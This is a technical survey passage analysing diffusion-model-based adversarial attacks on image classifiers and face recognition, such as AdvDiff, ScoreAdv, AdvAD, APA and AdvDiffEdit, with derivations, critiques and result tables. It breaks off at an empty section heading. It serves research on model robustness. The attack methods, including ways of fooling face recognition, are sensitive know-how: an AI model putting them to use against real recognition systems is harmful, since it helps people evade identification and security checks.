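If the distance penalty is heavy enough, even the exact minimum of U could leave the victim's answer unchanged. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik acknowledge that sampling from p_adv does not guarantee deception, and in their digit experiments they discard every sample that fails. Their method then ranks the remaining samples by how confidently another classifier recognises the original digit, and keeps the most probable ones under the generative model. Drawing repeatedly makes a success much more likely. In the pixel example, one draw succeeds 31 per cent of the time, but at least one of ten draws succeeds with probability 97 per cent. The reported white-box success rate of 100 per cent on digits results from the filtering, so it measures the whole search rather than a single sample.

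### Deriving the shifted reverse step

A diffusion model offers no formula for p_dis that a Langevin sampler could differentiate directly. It does offer reverse steps. Write one DDPM step as

xₜ₋₁ = μₜ + sₜ w,

where μₜ is the mean computed from the denoiser and sₜ is the standard deviation of the fresh noise. To sample from the product, each step has to take account of p_vic, but p_vic judges the finished image x₀, which does not exist yet. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik obtain a usable step through several approximations:

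1. **Splitting.** They write p_vic(x₀) as T equal factors p_vic(x₀)^(1/T) and give one to each of the T steps. The identity is exact, but they then sample the steps one at a time, ignoring how the current choice affects later factors.
2. **Denoised estimate.** They replace x₀ by the denoiser's estimate of the posterior mean. The paper computes the estimate from xₜ, which is already fixed when the sampler chooses xₜ₋₁, yet differentiates it as if it depended on xₜ₋₁.
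3. **Straight line.** They replace the logarithm of p_vic by its tangent at μₜ. This is reasonable when sₜ is small compared with the distance over which the victim's gradient changes.
4. **Nearby gradient.** They evaluate the gradient at xₜ instead of μₜ, which avoids another call to the denoiser.

Let h = −∇L(f(D(xₜ, σₜ)), y*) be the direction that makes the target label more probable. After these approximations, the log density of a candidate v for the next image is

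−‖v − μₜ‖²/(2sₜ²) + (c/T) h · (v − μₜ) + constant.

Completing the square gives a Gaussian with the same spread and a shifted mean, just as in the pixel example. The reverse step becomes

xₜ₋₁ = μₜ + (c/T) sₜ² h + sₜ w.

The gradient h passes through the victim and one call to the denoiser, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

The splitting has a cost that a case with an exact answer makes visible. Let the data be a single number with a standard normal distribution, and let the logarithm of p_vic rise with slope cg, so that p_adv is normal with mean cg. At noise level σ an ideal denoiser multiplies its input by 1/(1 + σ²), and later steps shrink any push by the same factor. If every push had full strength, c sₜ² h, the total shift for many small steps would be

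cg ∫ d(σ²)/(1 + σ²)² = cg,

which is correct. The split divides each push by T, so the final mean is only cg/T. With 1000 steps the sampler delivers a thousandth of the intended shift, because an early push should serve all the later factors as well as its own. Each step still approximates the factor assigned to it, but the steps together do not sample p_adv for the stated c. In practice the attacker can compensate by raising c, which then becomes a dial to set by experiment.

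Lamperski's theorem does not cover this sampler. The Langevin method runs on one fixed objective until its distribution settles, whereas the diffusion sampler passes through each noise level once and stops. The diffusion sampler also does not clip its updates to a bounded set, and it uses a learned denoiser with unknown error in place of an explicit distance. No theorem in the paper bounds how the approximations together affect the final distribution.

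In experiments on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, raising c from 5 to 20 made the attack more successful but easier to notice. Success against ResNet-50, which supplied the gradients, rose from 84.5 to 91.3 per cent, and average success against the other classifiers and defended models rose from 51.6 to 59.6 per cent. Annotators who saw the original and altered photographs side by side mistook the original for the altered one 31.2 per cent of the time at c = 5 and 25.4 per cent at c = 20. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so people could often spot the changes even at the lowest setting.

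### AdvDiff

Classifier guidance is an older technique for making a diffusion model generate images of a chosen class. It adds the gradient of a classifier's log probability for that class to every reverse step. An attacker can turn it around by asking the diffusion model for one class and the victim for another. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, give the true label y to a class-conditional diffusion model and take the gradient of the victim's probability for y*. The intended distribution is again a product,

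p(v | y) · p_f(y* | v),

where p_f is the victim's predicted probability. The diffusion model's idea of class y takes the place of closeness to a particular image.

AdvDiff first completes an ordinary reverse step and then pushes the result:

xₜ₋₁ ← xₜ₋₁ + γ sₜ² ∇ log p_f(y* | xₜ₋₁),

with guidance scale γ. The derivation completes the square in the same way as before but does not divide the push among the steps. It also omits the denoised estimate, so the victim sees the noisy image itself. Victims trained on clean photographs can make little of such an input, and Dai and colleagues report that guidance is ineffective early in the process. They suggest training a separate classifier for noisy images, which would give better gradients but would no longer be the victim.

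With DDIM, sₜ is zero and this push would vanish. The attack instead subtracts σₜ∇ log p_f(y* | xₜ) from the predicted noise. Because DDIM moves the image a fraction βₜ towards the clean estimate, the effect is an added shift of

βₜ σₜ² ∇ log p_f(y* | xₜ).

This amounts to adding the victim's gradient to the score and leaving the rest of the sampler unchanged.

Later denoising steps shrink the part of each push that points off the data manifold, as they do with gradients backpropagated through a purifier. The last pushes get little smoothing, but sₜ² is also small by then.

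AdvDiff also changes the starting noise. After generating a complete image x₀, it computes the victim's gradient there, adds a multiple of it to x_T and generates again, repeating this up to five times on ImageNet. The derivation estimates the victim's log probability at x_T with a first-order expansion around x₀. This expansion isn't justified because x_T is almost pure noise and far from x₀. The update treats the derivative of the entire reverse process as the identity matrix, the same approximation that BPDA uses for purifiers. It is still a plausible heuristic because it uses the victim's response to the finished image, and the attacker can check each new image directly.

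On ImageNet, 99.8 per cent of AdvDiff's images fooled ResNet-50. Guidance reduced image quality somewhat, raising the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 12.3 for the unguided model to 16.2. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. An untargeted version, which pushes away from y instead of towards y*, raised it to 22.8. Extreme guidance scales produced visibly noisy images.

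Only the label ties the image to its content, so the method depends on the diffusion model continuing to generate images of class y. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to mark handwritten digits that had turned into a different digit. The participants marked 102 of 1,000 AdvDiff images, compared with 425 of 1,000 from an older attack based on another kind of generative network. Counting every classifier answer other than y as a success would therefore overstate the attack's success rate.

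### ScoreAdv

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, keep AdvDiff's push after each reverse step and its repeated changes to the starting noise, and add a way to preserve the content of a reference photograph. They build a map m with values between 0 and 1 that is high where the reference image shows the most evidence for its true label. The map comes from ScoreCAM, which shows the classifier copies of the image with different regions emphasised and gives more weight to regions that raise the label's score. After each push, the attack blends in the reference x_ref at the current noise level:

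xₜ₋₁ ← (1 − m) ∘ xₜ₋₁ + m ∘ (x_ref + σₜ₋₁ z).

This is a soft version of the mask in Diff-rPGD. The final step adds no noise, so pixels with m = 1 end up exactly as in the reference, and the attack can alter only the other pixels. At intermediate values of m, blending reduces the noise because the two images carry independent noise. At m = 0.5, the noise level is only about 0.71σₜ₋₁. The denoiser still receives σₜ₋₁ as its noise level, so it is set to remove more noise than those pixels contain.

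When attacking classifiers, ScoreAdv feeds the noisy image to the victim model, as AdvDiff does. When attacking face recognition models, it feeds in the denoised estimate because, as Huang and Tang point out, these models are trained on clean images. The classifiers in their tests are also trained on clean images, and they do not explain why the argument should apply only to faces.

The main experiments used 1,000 diffusion steps, a guidance scale of 0.3 and three rounds of changes to the starting noise. The table gives success rates in per cent for 1,000 ImageNet images. The last two columns are averages over the nine models that did not supply the gradient.

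| Model supplying the gradient | ScoreAdv on that model | ScoreAdv on nine others | AdvDiff on nine others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.6 | 51.2 | 49.7 |
| VGG19 | 100.0 | 50.9 | 43.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 93.4 | 49.8 | 44.4 |
| ViT-B | 88.7 | 57.3 | 50.3 |

ScoreAdv's lead over AdvDiff is small with ResNet-50 and between five and seven points with the other models. The ScoreAdv paper presents these as targeted attacks, but its averages probably count any wrong label as a success. It reports that AdvDiff, using gradients from ResNet-50, fooled Inception-v3 on 47.2 per cent of images and ViT-B on 40.4 per cent. In Dai and colleagues' tests of AdvDiff, the targeted version reached only 14.9 and 17.8 per cent, and the untargeted version reached 42.7 and 36.0 per cent.

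On Inception-v3, adding DiffPure lowered ScoreAdv's success rate by 18.7 points to 74.7 per cent, compared with drops of 20.4 points for AdvDiff and 51.2 for PGD. Replacing the ScoreCAM map with one from GradCAM, a gradient-based alternative, lowered ScoreAdv's success rate on ResNet-50 from 97.6 to 92.6 per cent and worsened FID from 44.9 to 56.8. ScoreAdv's structural similarity to the reference was 0.832, barely above the 0.830 of AdvDiffuser, an earlier attack that inserts PGD steps into the reverse process.

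ScoreAdv's largest gains were on face recognition. Using gradients from the recognition model IR152, it fooled two other models, FaceNet on 83.9 per cent of images from one standard collection and MobileFace on 97.5 per cent. The best competing attacks reached 26.3 and 24.0 per cent. On a second collection, ScoreAdv beat the best competitor by 27 percentage points on FaceNet and 53 on MobileFace. None of these competitors was a diffusion-guided attack, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from ScoreAdv's design and how much from using a diffusion model at all.

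All these methods push after denoising, whereas the convergence results for combined methods mostly concern gradient steps taken before it.

### AdvAD

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, keep the equations of the reverse process but use no trained denoiser. They draw one noise vector z, form x_T = x + σ_T z, and use z itself as the noise prediction at every DDIM step. Left alone, this process walks straight back to the clean image x. The attack subtracts a small correction qₜ from the prediction, so each step becomes

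xₜ₋₁ = xₜ + (σₜ₋₁ − σₜ)(z − qₜ).

Adding up the steps cancels z:

x₀ = x + Σ (σₜ − σₜ₋₁) qₜ.

AdvAD clips every component of qₜ to between −ε/σ_T and ε/σ_T. The noise level falls by σ_T in total, so no pixel can change by more than ε. Li and colleagues prove this bound by induction in the scaled units of the original diffusion papers. Their theorem also shows that every intermediate estimate of the final image stays within ε of the clean image, and a further result shows that the estimate differs from the finished image by at most 2εσₜ/σ_T. On the 1000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, the first step can account for about 1 per cent of the allowed change, and the first 70 or so steps can account for half of it.

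Before clipping, the correction is

qₜ = σₜ ∇ log(1 − p_f(y | x̂ₜ)),

where x̂ₜ is the current estimate of the final image. This estimate subtracts the latest noise prediction from xₜ, so z cancels there too. The random noise therefore has no effect on the result beyond rounding errors. Li and colleagues present AdvAD as distinct from gradient ascent, but in σ notation it is a gradient attack with clipped steps whose sizes follow a noise schedule. It has no learned knowledge of realistic images, and nothing in it moves an image towards the data manifold. What keeps the content fixed is the limit on pixel changes.

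AdvAD's loss, log(1 − p), helps keep the changes small, where p is the victim's probability for the true label. Its gradient is −p times the gradient of the label's log-odds. The factor has size 0.99 if p = 0.99 at the start, but only 0.01 once the attack has brought p down to 0.01, so the pushes nearly stop. Increasing the cross-entropy loss uses −(1 − p) times the same vector, so the pushes are strongest after the victim has already failed. AdvDiff's untargeted version has this drawback because it follows the gradient of −log p.

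The theorem limits how far the image can move but does not show that the victim will misclassify it. For example, setting every qₜ to zero satisfies all the theorem's conditions and returns the clean image. A proof that the attack succeeds would also need to show that a misclassified image exists within the budget and that these gradient steps reach it. The schedule guarantees neither, and if the victim is robust around the clean image within that budget, no such misclassified image exists.

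In experiments against ResNet-50, AdvAD with 1000 steps succeeded on 99.7 per cent of images at ε = 8/255, 96.1 per cent at 2/255 and 87.4 per cent at 1/255. The bound holds equally for the 12.6 per cent of images on which the attack at 1/255 failed. At 8/255 the average Euclidean size of the perturbation was 1.06, compared with 8.17 for PGD, so AdvAD usually stayed well within the perturbation limit.

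The number of steps acts much like a step size. Cutting it from 1000 to 10 raised the perturbation's size to 7.21 and increased success against MobileNet-V2, a network the attack had not used, from 18.3 to 44.3 per cent. The 1000-step version's perturbations were smaller and so harder to see.

An extreme variant, AdvAD-X, skips the correction whenever the current estimate already fools the classifier, and weakens the correction outside the image regions that most affect the classification. It fooled ResNet-50 on every image, and the largest pixel change in each image averaged about 0.002, or half a brightness level. Li and colleagues had to feed these images to the network as unrounded numbers, because saving them as ordinary 8-bit images erases any change smaller than half a level.

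## Searching the diffusion model's latent variables

AdvAD's noise path leads back to the clean photograph by construction, but a trained diffusion model's sampling path may not. To search the model's latent variables around a particular photograph, an attacker first needs a latent that the model turns into that photograph. Attackers usually find one by inversion, which runs deterministic sampling backwards.

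### Inversion

A DDIM step from noise level σₜ down to σₜ₋₁ adds (σₜ₋₁ − σₜ) ẑ(xₜ, σₜ) to xₜ. Undoing the step exactly would require the noise prediction at xₜ, which is the very thing the attacker is trying to find. DDIM inversion uses the prediction at xₜ₋₁ instead:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + (σₜ − σₜ₋₁) ẑ(xₜ₋₁, σₜ₋₁).

Applying the DDIM inversion step K times to the clean image gives a latent x_K, and K ordinary DDIM steps from x_K approximately reproduce the image. For example, if the data are single numbers with a standard normal distribution, the ideal noise prediction is σx/(1 + σ²). Going from σ = 0.8 to σ = 1 and back then recovers 98.8 per cent of the starting value with one step each way, and 99.4 per cent with two.

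Most of the attacks below use Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. Its encoder compresses a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into an array of 28 × 28 × 4 numbers. The diffusion process runs on these 3136 numbers, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. In this section, x₀ is the compressed photograph and xₜ is a noisy version of it.

A text prompt c steers the denoising. Classifier-free guidance calls the network once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ∅, then uses the noise prediction

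ẑ(xₜ, ∅) + γ [ẑ(xₜ, c) − ẑ(xₜ, ∅)],

where a larger guidance scale γ strengthens the prompt's effect. Guidance can pull the denoising path away from the inverted one. Many attacks therefore adjust the numerical embedding of the empty prompt until guided denoising reproduces the photograph, a procedure called null-text inversion.

### What replaces the pixel budget

Let G(x_K, c) be the image that the model produces from x_K after K reverse steps under prompt c, followed by decoding. The attacker solves

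maximise L(f(G(x_K + δ, c)), y) over δ,

where f is a surrogate model in a transfer attack. If K covers the whole schedule, this is a search over the starting noise. A smaller K means searching an intermediate latent that still contains much of the photograph. The attacker can also leave x_K alone and search over the embedding of the prompt c.

The pixel budget does not carry over to any of these searches. As Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Transfer Attack*, the decoder is nonlinear, so a limit on latent values does not correspond to any particular limit on pixels. Clipping the decoded pixels and re-encoding them would not preserve the latent's structure. Attackers instead cap the change to each latent coordinate, run the inversion only partway, or add a loss term that penalizes visible changes.

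Shaar and colleagues' attack searches the encoder's latent with no diffusion steps. It subtracts a penalty from its objective, equal to ten times the average amount by which pixel values exceed a budget of 16/255. This is a weak constraint. If one pixel value in a hundred exceeds the budget by 0.1, the penalty is only 0.01, while the cross-entropy loss can rise by several units.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled eight other classifiers on 88.7 per cent of images on average, compared with 45.9 per cent for DiffAttack, which uses diffusion steps. The attack also averages its loss over random resizing and cropping, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Still, the result shows that a latent search can transfer well without any denoising.

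### DiffAttack and ACA

In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid the visible static left by earlier pixel attacks and the weaker transferability of earlier unrestricted attacks that changed colours or object attributes. Their method, DiffAttack, shares its name with Kang and colleagues' attack on purifiers but is unrelated to it.

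DiffAttack inverts the photograph part of the way and optimises the intermediate latent x_K. Chen and colleagues also tried perturbing the text embedding, as many image editors do, but those perturbations transferred poorly. The final loss is a weighted sum of three terms.

The first term is the surrogate's classification loss. The second uses the denoiser's cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each image position is linked to the words of the prompt, in this case the name of the object's class. DiffAttack averages the maps over the denoising steps and minimises the variance across positions. If four positions have values of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.0225, and it falls to zero when all four equal 0.25. DiffAttack thus treats the diffusion model as a second surrogate, on the theory that breaking the model's link between word and object may also fool unseen classifiers.

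The third term preserves the layout. Self-attention maps record how image positions relate to one another, and this term penalises their squared difference from the maps of an unperturbed copy. The choice of K also limits the change, because a perturbation can distort the whole scene if the image is inverted too far. With too little inversion, the attack cannot change the image enough to succeed.

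ACA, also from 2023, inverts the image all the way to the starting noise x_T. Earlier unrestricted attacks mostly changed one property at a time, such as colour or texture, whereas changing x_T can alter any part of the content. ACA optimises x_T with momentum and saves memory with a "skip gradient", which replaces the derivative of the whole denoising process with a constant multiple of the identity matrix, much as BPDA does for purifiers.

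Searching the starting noise x_T makes the image's content hard to control. Jiang and colleagues show that even a small perturbation of x_T can produce an image that no longer resembles the original. *SCA* (2024) tries to keep the meaning consistent by inverting the random DDPM sampler instead and adding semantic guidance during the search.

### APA

Jiang and colleagues, who include four of ACA's six designers, introduced the APA attack in 2025. They argue that similarity to the original image conflicts with attack success, so optimising both together gives a poor compromise. When they added a similarity penalty to the attack loss and increased its weight, the images became more similar to the originals but fooled fewer models. APA therefore handles the two aims in separate stages.

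The first stage fits the diffusion model to the photograph by training LoRA weights (small low-rank matrices added to the network's own weights) with the ordinary denoising loss on this one image. Afterwards the model produces something close to the photograph even from a perturbed x_T.

The second stage attacks x_T with ten sign steps of size 0.04, keeping every coordinate within 0.4 of its inverted value. It adds two things to ACA's search:

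- During the last ten denoising steps, it also adds the surrogate's gradient to the noise prediction, like the guided attacks of the previous section. The surrogate sees a blend of the clean latent and the current clean estimate, with more of the clean latent when the noise is high.
- It decodes the intermediate clean estimates, averages each with the finished image, applies random resizing, padding and brightness changes, and averages the attack loss over the results.

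With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the skip gradient, the basic search fooled other models on 48.3 per cent of images. Step-by-step guidance alone raised this to 54.9 per cent, averaging over intermediate estimates alone raised it to 62.4, and the two together raised it to 75.3. A version with checkpointed gradients reached the 88.0 per cent reported earlier, but it also inverted 10 steps instead of 50, so better gradients may not explain the whole gain.

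Searching the prompt embedding instead of x_T, also with checkpointing, gave 62.1 per cent but raised structural similarity from 0.69 to 0.82. The fitted model's reconstruction scored only 0.85 even without an attack, so about half of the latent attack's loss of similarity comes from passing the photograph through the model.

### HAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, object that ACA and DiffAttack perturb a single latent and then let denoising run without correction. They compared the noise predictions on clean and attacked paths and found that the two drifted apart as denoising went on. Their attack, HAM, adds a small perturbation at every one of the last 12 of 30 steps:

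1. Simulate the remaining denoising steps and compute the surrogate's gradient with respect to the current latent.
2. Add momentum and remove the component that points along the predicted noise.
3. Take a sign step, smaller when less noise remains.
4. Reset the mean and standard deviation of each latent channel to those of the clean path at the same step.
5. Take a DDIM step without a text prompt, using a second pass of self-attention in place of cross-attention.

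Wang and colleagues support this design with a theorem. Under their assumptions, the gradient's component off the manifold of noisy latents is much smaller than its component along the manifold. This is consistent with the Jacobian of an ideal denoiser, though the theorem gives no rate. But if the gradient already lies mostly along the manifold, the second step has little to remove. The step also removes only one of thousands of directions, and the sign function can restore part of it, as it does in Diff-PGD.

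In the ablation, dropping the text prompt improved FID from 69.7 to 62.9 but did not help transfer. Momentum and the projection together improved transfer, but the ablation did not test them separately. HAM took 21.6 seconds per image, compared with 29.9 for DiffAttack and more than 200 for ACA.

### IDATA

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, tackle the memory needed to backpropagate through many denoising steps. They build on EDICT, an exactly invertible form of diffusion that carries two copies of the latent, a and b. One reverse step computes

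a ← a + (σₜ₋₁ − σₜ) ẑ(b), then b ← b + (σₜ₋₁ − σₜ) ẑ(a),

and then mixes the copies slightly to keep them together. Each noise prediction uses the copy that is not changing, so the attacker can compute it again when running the step backwards. Suppose a = b = 1, the noise level falls by 0.2 and the predictor returns half its input. Then a becomes 0.9 and b becomes 1 − 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.91. Going back, 0.91 + 0.09 restores b, and 0.9 + 0.1 restores a, with no inversion error.

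The backward pass can rebuild every latent from the final pair, so activations don't need to be stored. This cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes. Checkpointing, which APA already used, should give a similar saving.

IDATA also restricts the perturbations the search can use. A Haar wavelet transform splits each 2 × 2 block of the latent into one average and three differences, and the attack changes only the average, so all four values shift by the same amount. IDATA uses a penalty on LPIPS in its loss instead of a pixel budget. LPIPS is a distance between the features that a pretrained network computes for two images, and a lower value means the images look more similar.

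In Pan and colleagues' ablation, with the invertible steps in place, the wavelet restriction lowered average success from 67.3 to 65.0 per cent and LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138. The restriction makes the changes less visible but slightly weakens the attack, which contradicts their claim that it improves transfer.

The next table gives both papers' transfer results as the average success rate, in per cent, on models other than the surrogate. The published averages for Inception-v3 in *IDATA* include the surrogate, so the table uses averages recalculated without it.

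| Surrogate | ACA (HAM's tests) | DiffAttack (HAM's tests) | HAM | ACA (IDATA's tests) | DiffAttack (IDATA's tests) | IDATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 60.4 | 66.6 | 60.5 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 62.3 | 34.5 | 56.1 | 36.7 | 34.6 | 37.6 |
| Swin-B | 63.2 | 59.7 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 61.2 | 65.0 |

HAM beats DiffAttack with every surrogate but loses to ACA with Inception-v3. IDATA leads its best competitor by less than two points throughout. ACA's result with Inception-v3 differs by 26 points between the papers, although IDATA's tests add only one target model, ConvNeXt. ACA's LPIPS also differs, at about 0.7 in one paper and 0.4 in the other, so the papers evidently ran it with different settings. Neither paper tests APA, and HAM and IDATA cannot be ranked against each other from the table.

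### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker with query access doesn't need a surrogate but has to estimate the victim's gradient. Let S(x) be the logarithm of the victim's probability for a wrong label when it sees the image decoded from latent x. The attacker draws q random Gaussian directions u₁, …, u_q and tests a short distance ζ each way along them:

ĝ = (1/(2qζ)) Σ [S(x + ζu_k) − S(x − ζu_k)] u_k.

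For small ζ, the difference in brackets is about 2ζ times the slope of S along u_k, so each term is about 2ζ u_k(u_k · ∇S). The average of u_k u_kᵀ is the identity matrix, so ĝ equals ∇S on average. This two-sided estimate is called NES. A one-sided version, ZOsignSGD, compares S(x + ζu_k) with S(x) and divides by qζ. It needs about half as many queries for the same number of directions, but curvature in S causes a larger error.

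With few directions, the estimate is mostly noise. For q directions in m dimensions, the cosine of the angle between ĝ and the true gradient is typically about √(q/(q + m + 1)), where 1 means perfect alignment. With 30 directions, it is about 0.10 for a latent of 3136 numbers and 0.014 for the photograph's 150,528 pixel values. Compression therefore makes the search easier even without denoising.

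### Querying the victim during denoising

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a query attack that uses these estimates inside the reverse process. The attack is called score-based because the victim model returns its class probabilities, often known as scores, which are unrelated to the score of a diffusion model.

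1. Encode the photograph and invert it over the last five of 20 DDIM steps, using null-text inversion to keep the reconstruction accurate.
2. Spend up to Q queries on the inverted latent, moving each coordinate by at most 0.1 in the direction of the estimated gradient's sign.
3. Take one DDIM step with the photograph's class name as the prompt.
4. Decode the new latent, which still contains noise, and repeat the queries and the move.
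5. Alternate the third and fourth steps until the latent reaches x₀, then decode it as the adversarial image.

The attack runs six rounds of queries, so Q = 120 allows at most 720 queries per image. If the decoded image already fools the victim, the round ends early and denoising continues. The wrong label is whichever incorrect label the victim currently assigns the highest probability. The limit of 0.1 per coordinate resets each round, so the perturbations can add up to 0.6 per coordinate.

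Chen, Cheng and colleagues motivate the push with the sampling derivation of Zhang, Zhang and Wischik. That derivation scales the push by the variance of the fresh noise, which is zero in DDIM, so Chen, Cheng and colleagues take only the direction from it and choose the size by experiment.

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven victim models: five convolutional networks, four transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolutions nor attention. The table gives the victims' average remaining accuracy in per cent. For the transfer attacks, each victim's accuracy is averaged over attacks that used the other models as surrogates.

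| Attack | Maximum queries | Remaining accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4 | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4 | 65.4 |
| ACA | 0 | 38.6 | 64.8 |
| APA, skip gradient | 0 | 28.0 | 65.2 |
| APA, checkpointing | 0 | 17.7 | 72.0 |
| ZOsignSGD in the latent | 360 | 21.3 | 59.4 |
| ZOsignSGD in the latent | 720 | 12.1 | 59.6 |
| The same with runner-up guidance, scale 1.5 | 725 | 7.9 | 63.0 |
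| The same with runner-up guidance, scale 2.5 | 725 | 6.1 | 67.4 |
| ZOsignSGD with prompt search | 665 | 15.4 | 60.1 |

With 720 queries, the attack reduced accuracy to 12.1 per cent, compared with 17.7 per cent for the best transfer attack. The clean photographs have an FID of 57.8 against the reference images. The query attack increased this by 1.8 and APA by 14.2. On four adversarially trained models, the query attack reduced accuracy to 9.6 per cent and APA to 16.5 per cent.

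The results varied by model. APA was slightly stronger on Swin-B, leaving 21.2 per cent accuracy compared with the query attack's 22.4, and nearly half of the query attack's total lead came from the two Mixers. The query attack also had more access, since a transfer attacker never sees the victim model's outputs. The comparison does not include the same query methods applied directly to pixels, so it cannot show how much the diffusion model helps.

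Chen, Cheng and colleagues tried six ways of using the queries, and the methods that change every latent coordinate at once did best. NES reduced accuracy to 12.6 per cent at 720 queries, almost the same as ZOsignSGD, whereas SimBA, which tests one coordinate at a time, left it at 70.8 per cent.

They also tested whether alternating between queries and denoising helps. A variant spent all its queries on the inverted latent and scored each candidate after full denoising. With the same limit of 0.1 and 360 queries, it left ResNet-50 at 34.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 21.8 per cent for the alternating attack. But the variant applies its limit only once, and at a limit of 0.15 it reached 20.9 per cent with an FID of 58.9, slightly better on both measures than an alternating run at 21.6 per cent and 59.8. The clearer advantage of alternating is speed, as it was 4.5 times faster.

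### Two kinds of guidance

Denoising with the original class name as the prompt tends to undo the attack. Chen, Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional mixture of three Gaussians, where the plain query attack succeeded in only 10 per cent of runs. They propose two ways to make the prompt help the attack instead.

Adaptive-target guidance asks the victim for its runner-up class at each step and adds

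s [ẑ(xₜ, c*) − ẑ(xₜ, ∅)]

to the noise prediction, where c* is the name of that class and s the strength. By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets is −σₜ times the gradient of log p(c* | xₜ) for an ideal model. In a DDIM step this shifts the latent by sβₜσₜ² times the gradient, which is AdvDiff's push with the diffusion model's own implicit classifier in place of the victim.

This guidance uses one query per step and succeeded in every run on the Gaussian mixture. On photographs it lowered accuracy for all six query methods, but it raised FID by 2.1 to 4.5 at s = 1.5 and by 5.4 to 9.3 at s = 2.5. FID rises because the guidance draws features of another class into the picture. If it adds enough of them, the victim's new label may be correct, and neither accuracy nor FID would show this.

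Target-search guidance stays close to the original prompt. It estimates how small changes to the prompt embedding affect the victim's output on the clean estimate, then takes one bounded sign step. With 60 latent queries per round, it lowered average accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points, depending on the query method, and raised FID by at most 0.7.

However, the prompt search itself uses up to 61 queries per step. For ZOsignSGD, spending a similar number on the latent was more effective, leaving 12.1 per cent accuracy instead of 15.4. SimBA gained much more from the prompt search, which left 55.0 per cent accuracy compared with 70.8. Used alone, the two forms of guidance left ResNet-50 with 85.2 and 67.9 per cent accuracy, so neither can replace the latent attack.

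### When the victim only accepts or rejects

Some systems return only a decision, with no probabilities. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) introduced Latent-HSJA for this setting. The attack starts with an image that the victim model already assigns to the target class, then moves that image's latent towards the original's without letting the label change. Chen, Cheng and colleagues adapted it to diffusion latents. Their version left ResNet-50 at 37.9 per cent accuracy after 360 queries and 45.2 per cent after 7,200. More queries made the attack weaker because they moved the images closer to the decision boundary, and many returned to the correct class when saved with 8-bit pixels.

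Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, take a different route with AdvDiffEdit. It uses diffuse-and-denoise rather than inversion and searches over the noise to add. The victim answers 1 if it misclassifies an image and 0 otherwise. One pass works like this:

1. Choose a strength t, the fraction of the noising process to run.
2. Draw up to 50 noise vectors. For each, add the noise to the compressed photograph, call the denoiser once for a clean estimate, decode it and query the victim. Keep the first noise vector that flips the answer.
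3. Refine this vector by trying small random changes. Accept a change only if the victim still errs and the decoded estimate moves closer to the original photograph.
4. Run the full reverse process and query the victim again. Stop if it still errs.

The one-step estimate reduces the compute needed for the search, but the remaining denoising can undo the flip. In that case, AdvDiffEdit starts another pass from the denoised result at a lower strength. If no draw works, it tries a higher strength.

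Wang and Cullina argue that a flip survives full denoising if the one-step estimate has enough margin, and that lower strengths require less margin. In their proposition, they define the margin as the distance to the nearest misclassified image and conclude that it is at least zero, which is true of any distance. A signed distance would fix this, but the result would still depend on an assumed limit on how much denoising changes the margin.

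The attack's success depends largely on the noise strength, t. Without refinement, it succeeded on 5.6 per cent of images when t was capped at 0.3, 35.5 per cent at 0.4, 75.4 per cent at 0.5 and 97.3 per cent at 0.6. The default search starts at 0.3 to protect image quality, so most successes must come from stronger noise. Refinement with about 1,000 queries removed visible artefacts but lowered success at 0.6 to 93.7 per cent.

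Images that AdvDiffEdit made against ResNet-50 fooled three other models on 59.5 per cent of photographs on average. DiffAttack reached 61.7 per cent and ACA 55.4 per cent, but both use gradients. HSJA, which searches pixels using only the target model's decisions, fooled the other models on 7.1 per cent after 5,000 queries. Its images were closer to the originals than AdvDiffEdit's, with an LPIPS of 0.043 compared with 0.144, but their FID was worse, at 115.0 compared with 68.2.

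## Noise levels, schedules and radii

AdvDiffEdit's success depends on how far along the noising process it starts, and most diffusion-guided attacks have a similar setting. Researchers express this setting as a number of steps, a fraction of the process or a standard deviation. They also set limits on changes to pixels and latents and on the moves of a random search, and all these numbers are easy to confuse.

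### Five lengths

In the table, n is the number of pixel values, m the number of latent values, and ρ the scale of a random trial move.

| Length | What it measures | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget ε | Largest change to any one pixel | PGD, Diff-PGD, AdvAD |
| Noise displacement √n·σ | Typical length of the added Gaussian noise | Diff-PGD and purifiers; AdvDiffEdit, with m in place of n |
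| Trial radius, about ρ√m | Length of one random move in a search | AdvDiffEdit's refinement |
| Latent bound | Largest change to any one latent value | APA (0.4), the query attack of Chen, Cheng and colleagues (0.1 per round) |
| Reach τ | Distance from the data manifold within which the nearest point is unique | Projection theorems only |

An attacker chooses the first four. The reach is a property of the data, and nobody knows its value for photographs.

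The trial radius ρ sets the size of each search step, though it is the easiest radius to misread as a limit on the attack. To refine a noise vector w, Wang and Cullina draw a random Gaussian direction u and try both w + ρu and w − ρu. They increase ρ a little after an accepted move and reduce it after a failed one. For a latent of 3136 numbers, w has a length of about 56, and with ρ = 0.1 each trial moves it by about 5.6. Accepted moves add up, so ρ does not limit how far w can move in total. AdvDiffEdit has no bound on the latent, and its cap on noise strength limits the change only indirectly.

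### A worked example

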